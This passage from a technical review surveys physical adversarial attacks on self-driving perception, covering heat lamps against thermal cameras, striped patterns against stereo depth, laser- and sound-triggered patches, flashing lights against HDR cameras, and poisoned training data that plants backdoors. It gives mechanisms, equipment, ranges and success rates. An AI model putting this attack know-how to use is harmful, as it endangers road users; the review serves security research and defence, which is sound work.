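$I_t$ is the estimate after step $t$, $I_{\text{new}}$ is the latest measurement and $\omega$ is the weight given to it. After $t$ steps, the original value's weight in the estimate is $(1-\omega)^t$. Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured $\omega \approx 0.2$ for the T2S. Since $0.8^{31}$ is about 0.001, the original value has almost no effect after 31 steps. This matches the 31 seconds the artefact took to reach full strength, by which time the attacker could be some distance away.

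On a 500-metre drive at 40 km/h, the detectors reported the false pedestrian in at least 91.8% of images from the T2S, 83.6% from the XK-C130 and 55.1% from the Boson. Creating a false pedestrian is harder than hiding a real one. The lamp stood half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the Boson, where it had to stay for about a minute at night and longer by day. The researchers suggest an attacker could do this at a red light, with the lamp at the roadside or in the car ahead. For a 120-second light and a camera that calibrates every minute, they estimate the attacker's chance of success at about 83%, but their formula exceeds 100% for exposures of more than 20 seconds, so it is only a rough guide.

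A third effect is a reflection inside the lens. Ordinary cameras turn such flares into polygons, but the round apertures of thermal cameras preserve the shape of the source, so a lamp shaped like a person produces a person-shaped ghost on the opposite side of the image. The attack worked well from a fixed position but less reliably when the test vehicle moved, because the lamp has to stay within a metre or two of the camera and its light has to reflect at the right angle. At 2.5 km/h, the three detectors reported the ghost in 76%, 28% and 24% of images.

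### Stripes that shift an obstacle

Stereo cameras have no need for heat or lasers to go wrong. Two lenses a distance $b$ apart see the same point at slightly different places in their images. The difference $d$, the disparity, gives the distance $Z$:

$$Z = \frac{F\,b}{d},$$

where $F$ is the focal length measured in pixels. To find $d$, the software slides one image across the other and looks for the shift with the lowest matching cost $C$. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes down what happens when the surface carries a repeating pattern:

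$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\,d+ns) \qquad \text{for every whole number } n.$$

The pattern repeats at a fixed pixel interval, so a point on one stripe matches its true counterpart and also points on the stripes that follow.

Some geometry shows how large the error can be. If the stripes repeat every $w$ metres on a flat surface facing the camera, then $s = Fw/Z$, and a match that is off by $n$ stripes gives the distance

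$$Z_n = \frac{F\,b}{d+ns} = Z\,\frac{b}{b+nw}.$$

If a stereo camera's lenses are 12 cm apart and an obstacle 10 metres away has stripes that repeat every 6 cm, a match that is off by one stripe puts the obstacle at either 6.7 or 20 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Errors that make an obstacle seem farther away can be much larger than errors that make it seem closer, because nothing can appear closer than the camera itself.

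When the pattern repeats perfectly, all these matches are about equally good, and small details determine which one the system selects. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace those details to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, and use them to influence the result. Their range of errors, from 20 metres too far to 12 metres too close, comes from the ZED2 camera. They also tested an Intel camera, two classic matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with lidar. The networks have a similar weakness, although nobody had designed the stripes to fool them.

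*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a real-world driving trial in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Part of the vehicle then seemed closer than it was, so the driving software braked unnecessarily. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. Making an obstacle seem 20 metres farther away could instead make a car brake too late, but the real-world trial did not show this.

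Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says these errors "can also happen naturally" with regular patterns such as the bars of a fence, and calls them a safety problem even without a sophisticated attacker. The team's countermeasure compares the candidate matches and suppresses the distance estimate when several fit equally well.

*DepthVanish* suggests that not every striped poster will fool a stereo model. When the researchers simply repeated a pattern inside a patch, the model estimated the patch's distance at 7.1 metres, against a true distance of 7. The attack worked only after they optimised the spacing. A model can use a patch's surroundings to find the right match, and the patterns that overcome this probably differ between models. Other attacks don't use repetition. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) computes a texture for a whole vehicle that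 blends it into the background in the depth estimate. An earlier method, *DoubleStar* (2021), shines two strong lights at the camera. The software mistakes the glare in the left and right images for a single object and reports an obstacle close by.

### Patches with a switch

A printed patch affects every car that passes, so an operator might notice the errors and look for the cause. *TPatch* describes a patch that avoids this by doing nothing until a sound reaches the camera of one particular car.

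Many cameras use a motion sensor to steady the image. Sound at the sensor's resonant frequency makes it report movement that isn't happening, and the camera's correction then blurs the picture. Zhu, Ji and colleagues computed a patch that needs this blur in order to work:

$$\arg\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}.$$

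$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$ is the attack loss on images with the chosen blur. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$ penalises the patch if it causes an error when the image has no blur or a different blur, such as that from a bumpy road. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}$ makes the patch resemble an ordinary picture, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. In outdoor tests with a real vehicle, the best results over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding an object and 86.4% for making a false one appear. The sound has to come from a nearby transmitter, either attached to the car, on a following vehicle or at the roadside. Liu and colleagues put TPatch's average at 59% from 7 metres.

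The L-HAWK attack uses a laser instead of sound. Most cameras read their sensor one row at a time, a design called a rolling shutter. A laser that flashes in step with the readout hits only some of the rows and leaves a coloured stripe across the image. Martinovic and co-authors (2021) had shown on seven cameras that such light can disrupt object detection. L-HAWK uses the stripe to switch on an adversarial patch. The attacker optimises the patch and the laser settings in turn, holding one fixed while adjusting the other.

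The stripe also contains ripples from light scattering inside the lens. Liu and colleagues photographed these with a real camera and added them to the simulated stripes. In a digital test, a method like TPatch's, which optimises the patch alone, succeeded in 15.2% of cases. Optimising the laser as well raised this to 41.8%, and adding the measured ripples raised it to 94.4%.

L-HAWK's best-known figure is a 91.9% success rate at 50 metres. The 50 metres is the distance between the laser and the car. The patch was much closer, because the car drove towards it from 15 metres away to 1 metre, at 5 km/h. The researchers filmed about 300 frames and scored the best 50 in a row, which at that speed cover just over 2 metres of road. The figure averages 100% for hiding a stop sign and 83.3% for making one appear (which comes to 91.7%, so there may be a small slip in the paper). Longer stretches give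 a different picture. Averaged over the three detectors, the shares of frames with the intended error, in per cent, were:

| | Best 50 frames | Best 100 frames | Best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an object | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Making one appear | 83.3 | 64.3 | 44.4 |
| Changing its class and box | 68.7 | 51.0 | 34.4 |

The hiding attack remains effective, while the other two attacks lose about half their success. Liu and colleagues note that the green laser spoils the sign's red colour and so makes the sign easier to hide, which may explain part of this difference. Some of the success attributed to the patch in the table may therefore be due to the laser. Results also depended on the camera. In stationary tests against YOLO v3, a false object appeared in 97.3% of the best 150 frames from a dashboard camera but in 23.3% from an iPhone, where the same laser made a stronger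 stripe.

Driving faster made the laser harder to aim. In tests that counted every valid frame, hiding attacks worked in 100% of frames at 10 km/h and 84% at 50 km/h, while the success rate of appearing attacks fell from 85.3% to 52%. The 50 km/h tests had only 25 valid frames.

A switched patch and a trained backdoor look alike from outside, since both do nothing until a signal arrives. In both attacks, the attacker minimises a sum with one part for the triggered case and one for everything else, but a backdoor attacker does this by adjusting the model's weights, and a switched-patch attacker by adjusting the printed pattern. A developer could therefore search the training data and model of a car attacked by L-HAWK and find nothing, because the hidden part of the attack is on the roadside.

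A switched patch requires no access to the training, but setting it off takes more than a balloon or a pair of cones. The attacker has to know the camera, have the detector or a similar one, put up the patch, and be near the car with the right equipment at the right moment. A software update may also stop the patch from working, because it was computed for one set of weights, whereas a backdoor in the training data can return with each new version of the model. However, the attacker can take the patch down again.

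Inspecting the street for adversarial patches may not help much either. Three published detection methods found L-HAWK's patches in fewer than 5% of cases while the laser was off, compared with at least 99% while it was on.

### Pulsed light and several exposures

A laser stripe exploits the order in which a camera reads its rows. FLASH, an attack described by Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, exploits the timing of a camera's exposures. A road at night has both headlights and deep shadow, too wide a range of brightness for one exposure. High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras therefore often take several short and long exposures in quick succession and merge them into one frame. This method relies on the light staying the same throughout.

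A flashing lamp breaks this assumption. The extra light that exposure $b$ receives is proportional to

$$Q_b = E\int_{W_b} s(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $E$ is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera, $W_b$ is the time during which exposure $b$ collects light, and $s(\tau)$ describes the pulses, with values between 0 for dark and 1 for full brightness. A long exposure usually catches more of the pulses than a short one. The camera then has several versions of the scene that contradict one another, and the merged frame can come out too dark, too bright or with little contrast. The attacker doesn't need to know how the camera merges its exposures and doesn't have to synchronise the lamp exactly with them.

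The researchers compared FLASH with steady light of the same measured brightness. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and on a Wyze security camera 33.7% were. Other cameras mostly produced brighter images. These percentages are relative to a scene lit by a lamp, not an unlit one. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH, so the typical attacked frame was only about a fifth darker than the unlit scene.

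It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from merging exposures. On a comparison camera that took single exposures, 27% to 30% of frames still lost at least half their brightness. Losses of 80% or more were much rarer on this camera, at 1% to 6%, which supports the HDR explanation for the most extreme cases.

The test closest to driving used a comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device running the open-source software OpenPilot. The car was parked with the lamp 3 metres straight ahead, level with the camera. The part of the image that showed a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead, with glare around them. The screen normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under FLASH it showed neither.

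This trial compared the flashing lamp with one that was switched off, so a steady light that dazzled the camera might also have removed the path from the screen. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that the trial doesn't establish a failure of object detection, planning or control. Radar and lidar would not register the flashes, but they can't replace the camera for reading signs or traffic lights.

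Distance and daylight limit the attack further. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and by day it changed the image's brightness by less than 8% even at the closest settings. As a defence, the researchers tried leaving out any exposure that didn't match the expected brightness. In 756 simulated night scenes, this removed the spoiled exposure every time and cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%, though they spoiled only the longest of the three exposures.

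### Equipment, aim and distance

Success rates understate how much the attacks differ in what an attacker needs to carry them out on the street. The distances below are the ones researchers tested, and larger or stronger equipment could extend some of them.

| | Equipment | Position and aim | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | A printer | In the camera's view, up to about 12 m away for a 60 cm patch | The model's weights, or a similar model |
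| Bulb board or heated clothing | Small bulbs, or hot and cold materials | On the person; no aiming | A detector to design it on |
| Heat lamp that hides people | A commercial heat lamp | In the thermal camera's view, up to 50 m away; no precise aiming | How the camera equalises its images |
| Heat lamp that creates a pedestrian | A lamp with a cut-out shape | 0.5 to 3 m from the camera, for seconds to more than a minute | Roughly when the camera calibrates |
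| Stereo pattern | A print or a projector | On the obstacle | How stereo matching works |
| TPatch | A patch and an ultrasonic transmitter | Transmitter on the car or a few metres away | The camera type and a similar detector |
| L-HAWK | A patch, a laser and tracking equipment | Laser up to 50 m away, aimed at the lens, mostly within 30° of its axis | The camera type and a similar detector |
| FLASH | A flashing lamp | In front of the camera, mostly within 10 m and in the dark | That the camera merges exposures |

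L-HAWK has the longest range of the attacks that can be switched on and off, but it also needs the most skill, because someone has to keep a laser aimed at the camera lens of a moving car. The car still has to be close to the patch, and at 50 km/h it covers the last 12 metres before the patch in less than a second.

The heat lamp and the stereo pattern require the least from an attacker. Neither needs access to the perception model's weights, and the lamp hid a pedestrian from 50 metres without precise aim. They are also the two attacks whose conditions arise by accident. A hot object in a street of mixed temperatures can darken a pedestrian in a thermal image, and direct sunlight before a calibration can leave a false shape behind. A developer who found such errors in recorded drives could not easily tell whether someone had caused them.

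## When a wrong frame becomes a wrong manoeuvre

Most of the success rates given so far are shares of frames or images, but a car doesn't brake or steer because of one frame. A camera recording 20 frames per second captures more than 50 frames while a car at 25 mph covers the last 30 metres to a stop sign. An attack that succeeds in half of those frames may make the car run the sign or may have no effect, depending on which frames they are, how long the software keeps an object on record after last detecting it, and how much distance the car needs to stop.

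### How tracking filters out brief errors

Detectors make occasional mistakes without any attacker, so driving software rarely relies on a single detection. A tracker typically starts a record of an object, called a track, only after the detector has found the object in $H$ consecutive frames. It deletes the track only after $R$ consecutive frames without the object. Baidu's Apollo system uses $H=4$ and $R=6$, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, while a research tracker they also considered waits for 40 missed frames. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the graffiti trigger.)

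Suppose a hiding attack makes the detector miss an object in a share $q$ of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that the detector misses $R$ given frames in a row is then

$$P = q^R.$$

An attack that works in 70% of frames has a 12% chance of working in all six frames of a given stretch and almost no chance of working in all 40 frames of a longer one. At 98%, the chances are 89% and 45%. A whole approach contains many stretches of either length, so the chance of losing the track at some point is higher.

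Consecutive frames aren't independent, because each one looks much like the last. If glare spoils a patch in one frame, it probably spoils it in the next, so missed detections tend to cluster. Two attacks with the same 50% success rate can therefore have opposite results. The tracker keeps a sign's track if the attack hides the sign in every other frame, but deletes the track if the attack hides the sign for the whole second half of the approach.

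The same filter works against appearing attacks. If a false object shows up in half the frames, it has about a 6% chance of appearing in every frame of any given run of four.

This protection depends on the tracker keeping an object's history. Uber's software in Tempe erased that history each time it reclassified the object. End-to-end models may have no separate tracker. *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some of the frames made such models drive significantly worse in closed-loop simulation.

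### Stop signs at city speeds

Even when an attack deletes a track, the car may recover if enough road remains. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car braking hard, at 6 m/s², needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If its detector can first find a stop sign at 30 metres, a car at 25 mph can miss the sign for almost 20 metres, or 1.8 seconds, and still stop in time. At 35 mph, it can miss the sign for only about 10 metres, or 0.6 seconds.

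Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs could overcome both the tracker and this margin. They printed the attacked signs at full size, filmed them from the road from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often a detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a driving system with a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and conventional speed and steering controllers in a simulator, and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at the measured rates.

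*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) tested five pairings of attack and detector, with ten runs at each of three speeds. The car stopped at the line in all 150 runs, although the most successful attack had a per-frame success rate of 71.2%. The paper cites this contrast as a reason to test attacks in a closed loop on real hardware.

The 71.2% is how often the detector YOLO v2 missed a stop sign carrying the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, averaged over nine distance ranges. By the same measure, it missed a clean sign 66.4% of the time, and beyond 20 metres it could not detect the sign even without stickers. The stickers increased the miss rate only within 10 metres, where a car at 25 mph can no longer stop. Most of the 71.2% therefore reflects the detector's short range, which makes the contrast with no violations less surprising.

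Other attacks reduced detection at longer range, but not enough. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the stop line. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames under one attack, far too many for the tracker to delete it.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the driving task. Methods for computing patches had treated all sizes of the sign in the image as equally likely. In a real approach they aren't. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = Lf/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance $D_0$ and the camera takes $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size $s$ is

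$$F = \left(D_0 - \frac{Lf}{s}\right)\frac{\eta}{v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}.$$

The camera therefore records about four times as many frames with the sign near 30 pixels wide as with it near 60. The redesigned attacks use this distribution and concentrate on distances at which the car can detect the sign and still stop. None of the original versions had caused a violation. The new ones gave these results:

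| | Frames missed, original → redesigned (%) | Violations at 25 mph (%) | At 30 mph (%) | At 35 mph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's method, YOLO v2 | 71.2 → 87.8 | 100 | – | – |
| FTE (a 2022 attack), YOLO v3 | 53.3 → 70.4 | 40 | 100 | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0 → 62.3 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The comparison includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign. The 10% result required an extra smoothing term. The last row shows that per-frame rates can be misleading. The redesigned FTE attack hid the sign in 62.3% of frames, compared with 71.2% for the original stickers, yet at 35 mph the car crossed the line in every run.

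The original attacks also worked under some settings. When the car braked at a gentler 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. With hard braking, it caused none. But gentle braking from 35 mph takes 36 metres, and at that distance the detector found even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames. The car might sometimes have overrun a clean sign too, but the researchers don't report a clean-sign test under these settings.

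*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports the opposite outcome for older attacks, including one by Eykholt and colleagues. In the CARLA simulator, a car stopped for a clean sign but braked too late for the altered signs and drove past them. Whether a delay causes a violation depends on how much distance the system has to spare, so neither result shows what a different car would do.

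### Thirty attacks on four production cars

A simulator running open-source software can't show how a carmaker's own sign recognition responds to an attack. The stop-sign study's first author and several co-workers therefore tested printed attacks on four production car models. The work is a chapter of Wang's (2024) dissertation, *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, and the team presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

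The researchers used three published methods to compute patterns meant to hide signs from the cars' detectors. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used open-source detectors as stand-ins. They printed the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, driving past each sign three times at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers. Both were on the same car model and worked in all three runs.

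Earlier papers mostly counted frames or images, while this test counted whole passes, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A system may still detect a sign on every pass even if it misses the sign in half the frames. The lower figure therefore reflects both poor transfer to unknown models and the way a complete system combines frames. With only three runs per combination, an attack that never worked in this test might still work some of the time.

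The low speed probably helped the cars recognise the sign. A car approaching at 5 mph has five times as long to do so as one at 25 mph, and takes five times as many pictures. An attack that failed in this test could do better in normal traffic, although the researchers did not test that.

### Signs that stay in memory

While testing the cars, the team noticed that some kept acting as if a sign was there after it had disappeared from view. To investigate, they showed a car a sign briefly, hid it, waited and then drove past the place where it had stood. In three of the four models, the system stored the sign and its location until the car passed that point.

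This spatial memory makes sense for signs, which don't move and often disappear behind a lorry before the car reaches them. Unlike a tracker's tolerance for missing frames, it doesn't run out after a fixed number of them. This makes it much harder for an attacker to hide a sign, but much easier to make the car register one that isn't there.

Divide the approach into $n$ segments, and let $h_i$ be the chance that a hiding attack keeps the system from registering the sign anywhere in segment $i$. One failure is enough for the system to store the sign. The attack must therefore succeed in every segment, and if the segments are independent, its overall success rate is

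$$S_{\text{hide}} = h_1 h_2 \cdots h_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i.$$

For an appearing attack, let $a_i$ be the chance that the system registers the false sign in segment $i$. The attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has a probability of $\prod (1-a_i)$. Its success rate is therefore

$$S_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i).$$

If each attack has a 50% chance of working in each of three segments, a hiding attack, which must work in all three, succeeds in $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of approaches. An appearing attack, which has to work in only one, succeeds in $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$. With five segments, the figures are 3.1% and 96.9%. An average over frames would give 50% for both attacks.

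Where in the approach an attack succeeds can matter even more. Suppose an attack always works in the far segment, works half the time in the middle one and never works close up. Its average success rate is still 50%, but it always fails as a hiding attack and always succeeds as an appearing attack.

Assuming independence is again a simplification. If a patch either works or fails for an entire approach, for example because of the light that day, both kinds of attack succeed 50% of the time. Real success rates probably lie between 50% and the figures from the formulas.

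The commercial test covered only hiding attacks, the kind that spatial memory resists best. Its 6.67% figure is therefore little evidence of how easily someone could make the same cars display a false sign.

### False signs on production cars

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced DiffSign, which uses an image generator to design posters that detectors misidentify as traffic signs. A typical poster has a sign's general shape and colour but a ghost or a panda in place of the text. Of 121 volunteers, 21% thought the images showed a real sign, compared with 90% for images of actual signs.

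The researchers used an open-source detector to design the posters, then tested them on production cars from two leading brands. They drove each car past a poster ten times in every scenario while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away so that a sign stored during one run couldn't be counted again in the next. The cars reported a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

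Memory may explain part of the gap between 97% and the earlier 6.67%, but the posters also transferred better between detectors. In digital tests on eight open-source detectors, DiffSign averaged 82.7%. An older appearing attack reached 98.6% on the detector it was designed for but at most 20.4% on the others. Poor transfer was therefore partly a weakness of the older attacks, and cars that resisted them may not resist newer ones.

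The 97% figure refers only to what appeared on a display, and the test did not record whether either car slowed down. In a simulator, a car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with three older attacks. The older posters became recognisable only at close range, about 15 metres for one of them, compared with 30 metres for DiffSign. This qualifies the formula for appearing attacks, because a detection in any single segment may put a sign on the display but changes the driving only if the car still has room to respond.

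### Shifting a car to another lane

Attackers can also exploit a tracker's tolerance for missing frames, because a false track persists after the frames that caused it. *ControlLoc*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, used this to make a vehicle appear to move sideways. (The lead author is not the Ma of the T-shirt backdoor.) The paper cites an earlier estimate that an attack on detection alone would have to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have a significant effect; its own attack needs about three frames.

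The attacker displays a pattern on a monitor at the back of a vehicle. In the first attacked frame, the detector's box around that vehicle shifts sideways. The tracker accepts the shifted box as the same vehicle only if it overlaps the old one enough. It measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For two boxes of equal size and width $w$, one of them shifted by $\delta$, that ratio is

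$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w-\delta}{w+\delta}, \qquad \text{so a threshold } T \text{ allows} \qquad \delta \le w\,\frac{1-T}{1+T}.$$

If the threshold were 0.5, the box could move in a single frame by a third of the vehicle's width, or about 60 cm for a typical car.

The tracker interprets the jump as sideways motion. For the next three frames, a different pattern hides the vehicle from the detector, so no detection corrects the estimate and the track keeps drifting. By the time the detector finds the vehicle again, its real box no longer overlaps the track. The tracker treats it as a new object, which has to appear in $H$ frames before the tracker confirms it, and keeps the false track for up to $R$ frames. A printed patch couldn't do this, because the pattern has to change between frames.

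The attack can make the vehicle ahead seem to leave the lane, so that the victim drives into it, or make a parked vehicle seem to pull out, so that the victim brakes unnecessarily. On recorded clips with four detectors and four trackers, it succeeded in 98.1% of cases. An attack counted as successful if the other vehicle's real bounding box no longer matched any track. That is a step closer to a crash than a missed detection, but it doesn't show that the victim would crash.

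For the physical test, Ma and colleagues put a 32-inch monitor on a real vehicle and hid the patterns in an advertising video. They filmed it from an approaching car, taking five clips in each of 72 combinations of light, angle and background, and ran the clips through Apollo's detector and tracker. The attack worked in 79% of clips, ranging from 73% at night to 87% under cloud, while an earlier attack of the same kind never worked.

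The researchers then fed the measured false movements into a simulator running Apollo. The paper's abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%. The detailed results, from runs with other traffic, rain and fog, give 72.1% and 82.9%. Neither happened without the attack. Collisions were rarer at 10 km/h because the false track often expired before the car reached the vehicle in front. False stops were rarer at high speed because the car could pass the parked vehicle before its track had drifted far enough to trigger one.

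When Apollo combined the sensors but relied mainly on the camera, the attack still succeeded 76.8% of the time. When it relied mainly on lidar, it could often correct the error. The attacker has to know the detector's weights, and the researchers did not test a commercial driving system.

### What the tests imply about the danger

This evidence could mean that published attacks overstate the danger. Only two of 30 attacks worked on production cars, and none of the unmodified stop-sign attacks made a simulated car run a sign under the main settings. Ma and colleagues, who have reason to stress the threat, acknowledge that adversarial attacks have generally had limited effects on commercial systems. Many headline percentages also come from slow approaches, selected frames or distances too short for the car to stop.

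One car model missed the sign in every run under two attacks, which supports the opposite reading. An attacker needs a method that works on only one model. Someone could rent a popular car, print several published patterns and drive past them on a quiet road until one works. The same sign would probably fool other passing cars of that model with the same software. The low average across models therefore understates the risk to people travelling in the vulnerable one.

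Both readings fit the data. A researcher can use the average to estimate how well a published attack is likely to transfer to an unfamiliar car, and the older hiding attacks are likely to transfer poorly. A carmaker needs to know whether any available attack works on its own model, which it can't learn from an average over competitors' cars. Results also go out of date quickly as attacks and cars change. DiffSign appeared in 2025, the year after Wang's dissertation reported the commercial test, and a software update may have fixed the vulnerable car or made another one vulnerable.

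The consequences of an attack are harder to judge than its success rate. In many production cars, sign recognition informs a driver who can still see the road, so a missing speed limit on the display may change nothing. A robotaxi has no driver to notice the error, but it may have a map that lists the stop signs. A false 5 km/h limit could be more dangerous than a hidden sign if the car brakes for it in fast traffic. Lane-keeping errors leave less time for a driver or a map to correct them. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, patches on the road surface have made lane-centring systems steer out of their lane in less time than a driver takes to react.

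### From signs to pedestrians

The warning about per-frame rates applies to pedestrians as much as to signs. A car has to detect a person before its braking distance runs out, and frames closer than that count for little. The reassuring result for unmodified attacks does not carry over, however. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested a published adversarial T-shirt, adding its pattern digitally to real video of a pedestrian, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs. With a pattern redesigned in the same way as the stop-sign attacks, it did so in 82%. The collision rates, in per cent of ten runs each, were:

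| | YOLO v2, original / redesigned | YOLO v3, original / redesigned | YOLO v5, original / redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 70 |
| 30 mph | 100 / 100 | 50 / 100 | 10 / 80 |
| 35 mph | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 60 / 90 |

Braking distance explains much of the pattern. With YOLO v3, the original shirt hid its wearer in only 3.8% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, but in 75.7% between 20 and 25 metres. A car at 25 mph could still stop after detecting the person at the shorter distance, but at 35 mph it had to detect them from farther away, where the shirt usually hid them. The study doesn't report how often the car hit a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the detectors' limited range may account for some of these collisions, as it partly did for the stop-sign results.

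Spatial memory can't protect a pedestrian the way it protects a sign. A car can store a stop sign's position until it drives past, but a person may have walked several metres since the last detection. The system has to predict where the person went and eventually drop the track, or it would keep braking for people who had left the road. With a limit of six frames at 20 frames per second, it would drop the track after 0.3 seconds. The product formula for hiding attacks, which makes signs look hard to hide, therefore doesn't apply to people. The formula for appearing attacks doesn't apply either, because a false pedestrian has to keep appearing for the car to keep reacting.

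At their most effective, the T-shirt backdoor and the heat lamp hid people in nearly every frame. A tracker can fill gaps between detections, but it can't follow a person the detector never finds.

Pedestrians have an advantage over signs because lidar and radar can detect them too. This helps against a pattern that affects only the camera, but less against an object designed to fool several sensors. Wang describes a specially shaped traffic cone that fooled both Apollo's camera and its lidar. In 100 simulated runs, the car always hit that cone and never hit a normal one.

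Both tests on production cars covered only signs, so they give no collision rate for pedestrians. Repeating them with people would be dangerous. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studies pedestrians whose patterned T-shirts make a car mistake them for a stop sign. Because of the danger and the cost, it measured the car's reactions only in simulation. Using a dummy on a closed track would avoid the danger and could show whether a production car stops.

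## Finding a backdoor in data or in a trained model

Testers can use a dummy on a closed track to check whether a car stops for a person in a particular T-shirt, but they first have to choose which pattern to test. They can compute an adversarial patch or take one from a published paper, but only the attacker knows what triggers a backdoor, which could be a balloon, a cargo bag or a pair of cones.

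### Why ordinary validation misses it

Suppose the trigger appears in a share $p$ of ordinary frames, and a developer tests the model on $n$ frames picked at random. The chance that the test set contains the trigger at all is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the trigger occurs in one frame in a million, the chance that a test set of 10,000 frames contains it at least once is $1 - 0.999999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$, or about 1%. A 95% chance would require about 3 million frames.

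A continuous recording is less likely to include a trigger, because a trigger that comes into view stays there for many frames. If it stays for 5 seconds at 20 frames per second, it appears in 100 consecutive frames. A trigger present in one frame in a million on average would therefore be encountered about once every 1,400 hours of driving. A recording of 10,000 consecutive frames lasts just over eight minutes and has about a 0.01% chance of including that encounter.

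Even then, the tester would have to notice the one missed detection, which looks like any other mistake. The methods below therefore try to find the backdoor without waiting for the trigger to appear.

### Auditing the training data

If the attacker poisoned the data, the evidence has to be in the training set. An audit takes in the images, their labels and a record of who supplied and changed them. Inspectors then relabel a random sample and compare the results. If the dataset contains $k$ poisoned images, the inspectors check a share $s$ of all images, and they recognise every false label they see, the chance that they find nothing is about

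$$(1-s)^k.$$

Han and colleagues made a lane-detection model output bent lanes by poisoning as few as 20 of 3,626 training images. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 20, inspectors would have to check about 14% of the dataset, or 500 images, at random. With 100 poisoned images, they would need to check only 3%. The required share depends on the number of poisoned images, not the size of the dataset, so finding one of 20 in a million images would mean checking about 140,000. Records of which supplier delivered each image can reduce this work. If a developer distrusts one supplier that delivered a twentieth of the data, inspectors can sample only that supplier's images.

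An audit fails when the label looks right, as with the rescaling trick, the lidar object on correctly labelled cars and the genuine footage used to poison a world model. It can also miss changes someone makes afterwards. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, recount a press report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of AI models by altering code. They also consider it practically impossible to validate every sample in a modern training set.

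### Checking images after rescaling

A developer can detect an image-scaling attack by saving the shrunken images and having people inspect them. Software can also enlarge each shrunken image and measure how much it differs from the original. An ordinary photograph loses only fine detail, while a manipulated one becomes a different scene.

Han and colleagues suggest a comparison of this kind. They also suggest randomly cropping or rotating images before scaling, so that the scaling function no longer picks out the pixels the attacker altered. They did not test either idea. They expect that choosing the scaling function at random would help little, because an attacker can prepare for all the common ones.

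They did test one defence, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it and should remove isolated altered pixels. The cones were still there after they filtered a manipulated image. The filtered image's histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness, hardly differed from that of the unfiltered image, so comparing the two didn't reveal the manipulation either. They show only one example, so a filter might work on others.

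None of these checks helps against cones that are plainly visible at full size, next to a lane that someone has drawn wrongly.

### Outliers in weights and raw detections

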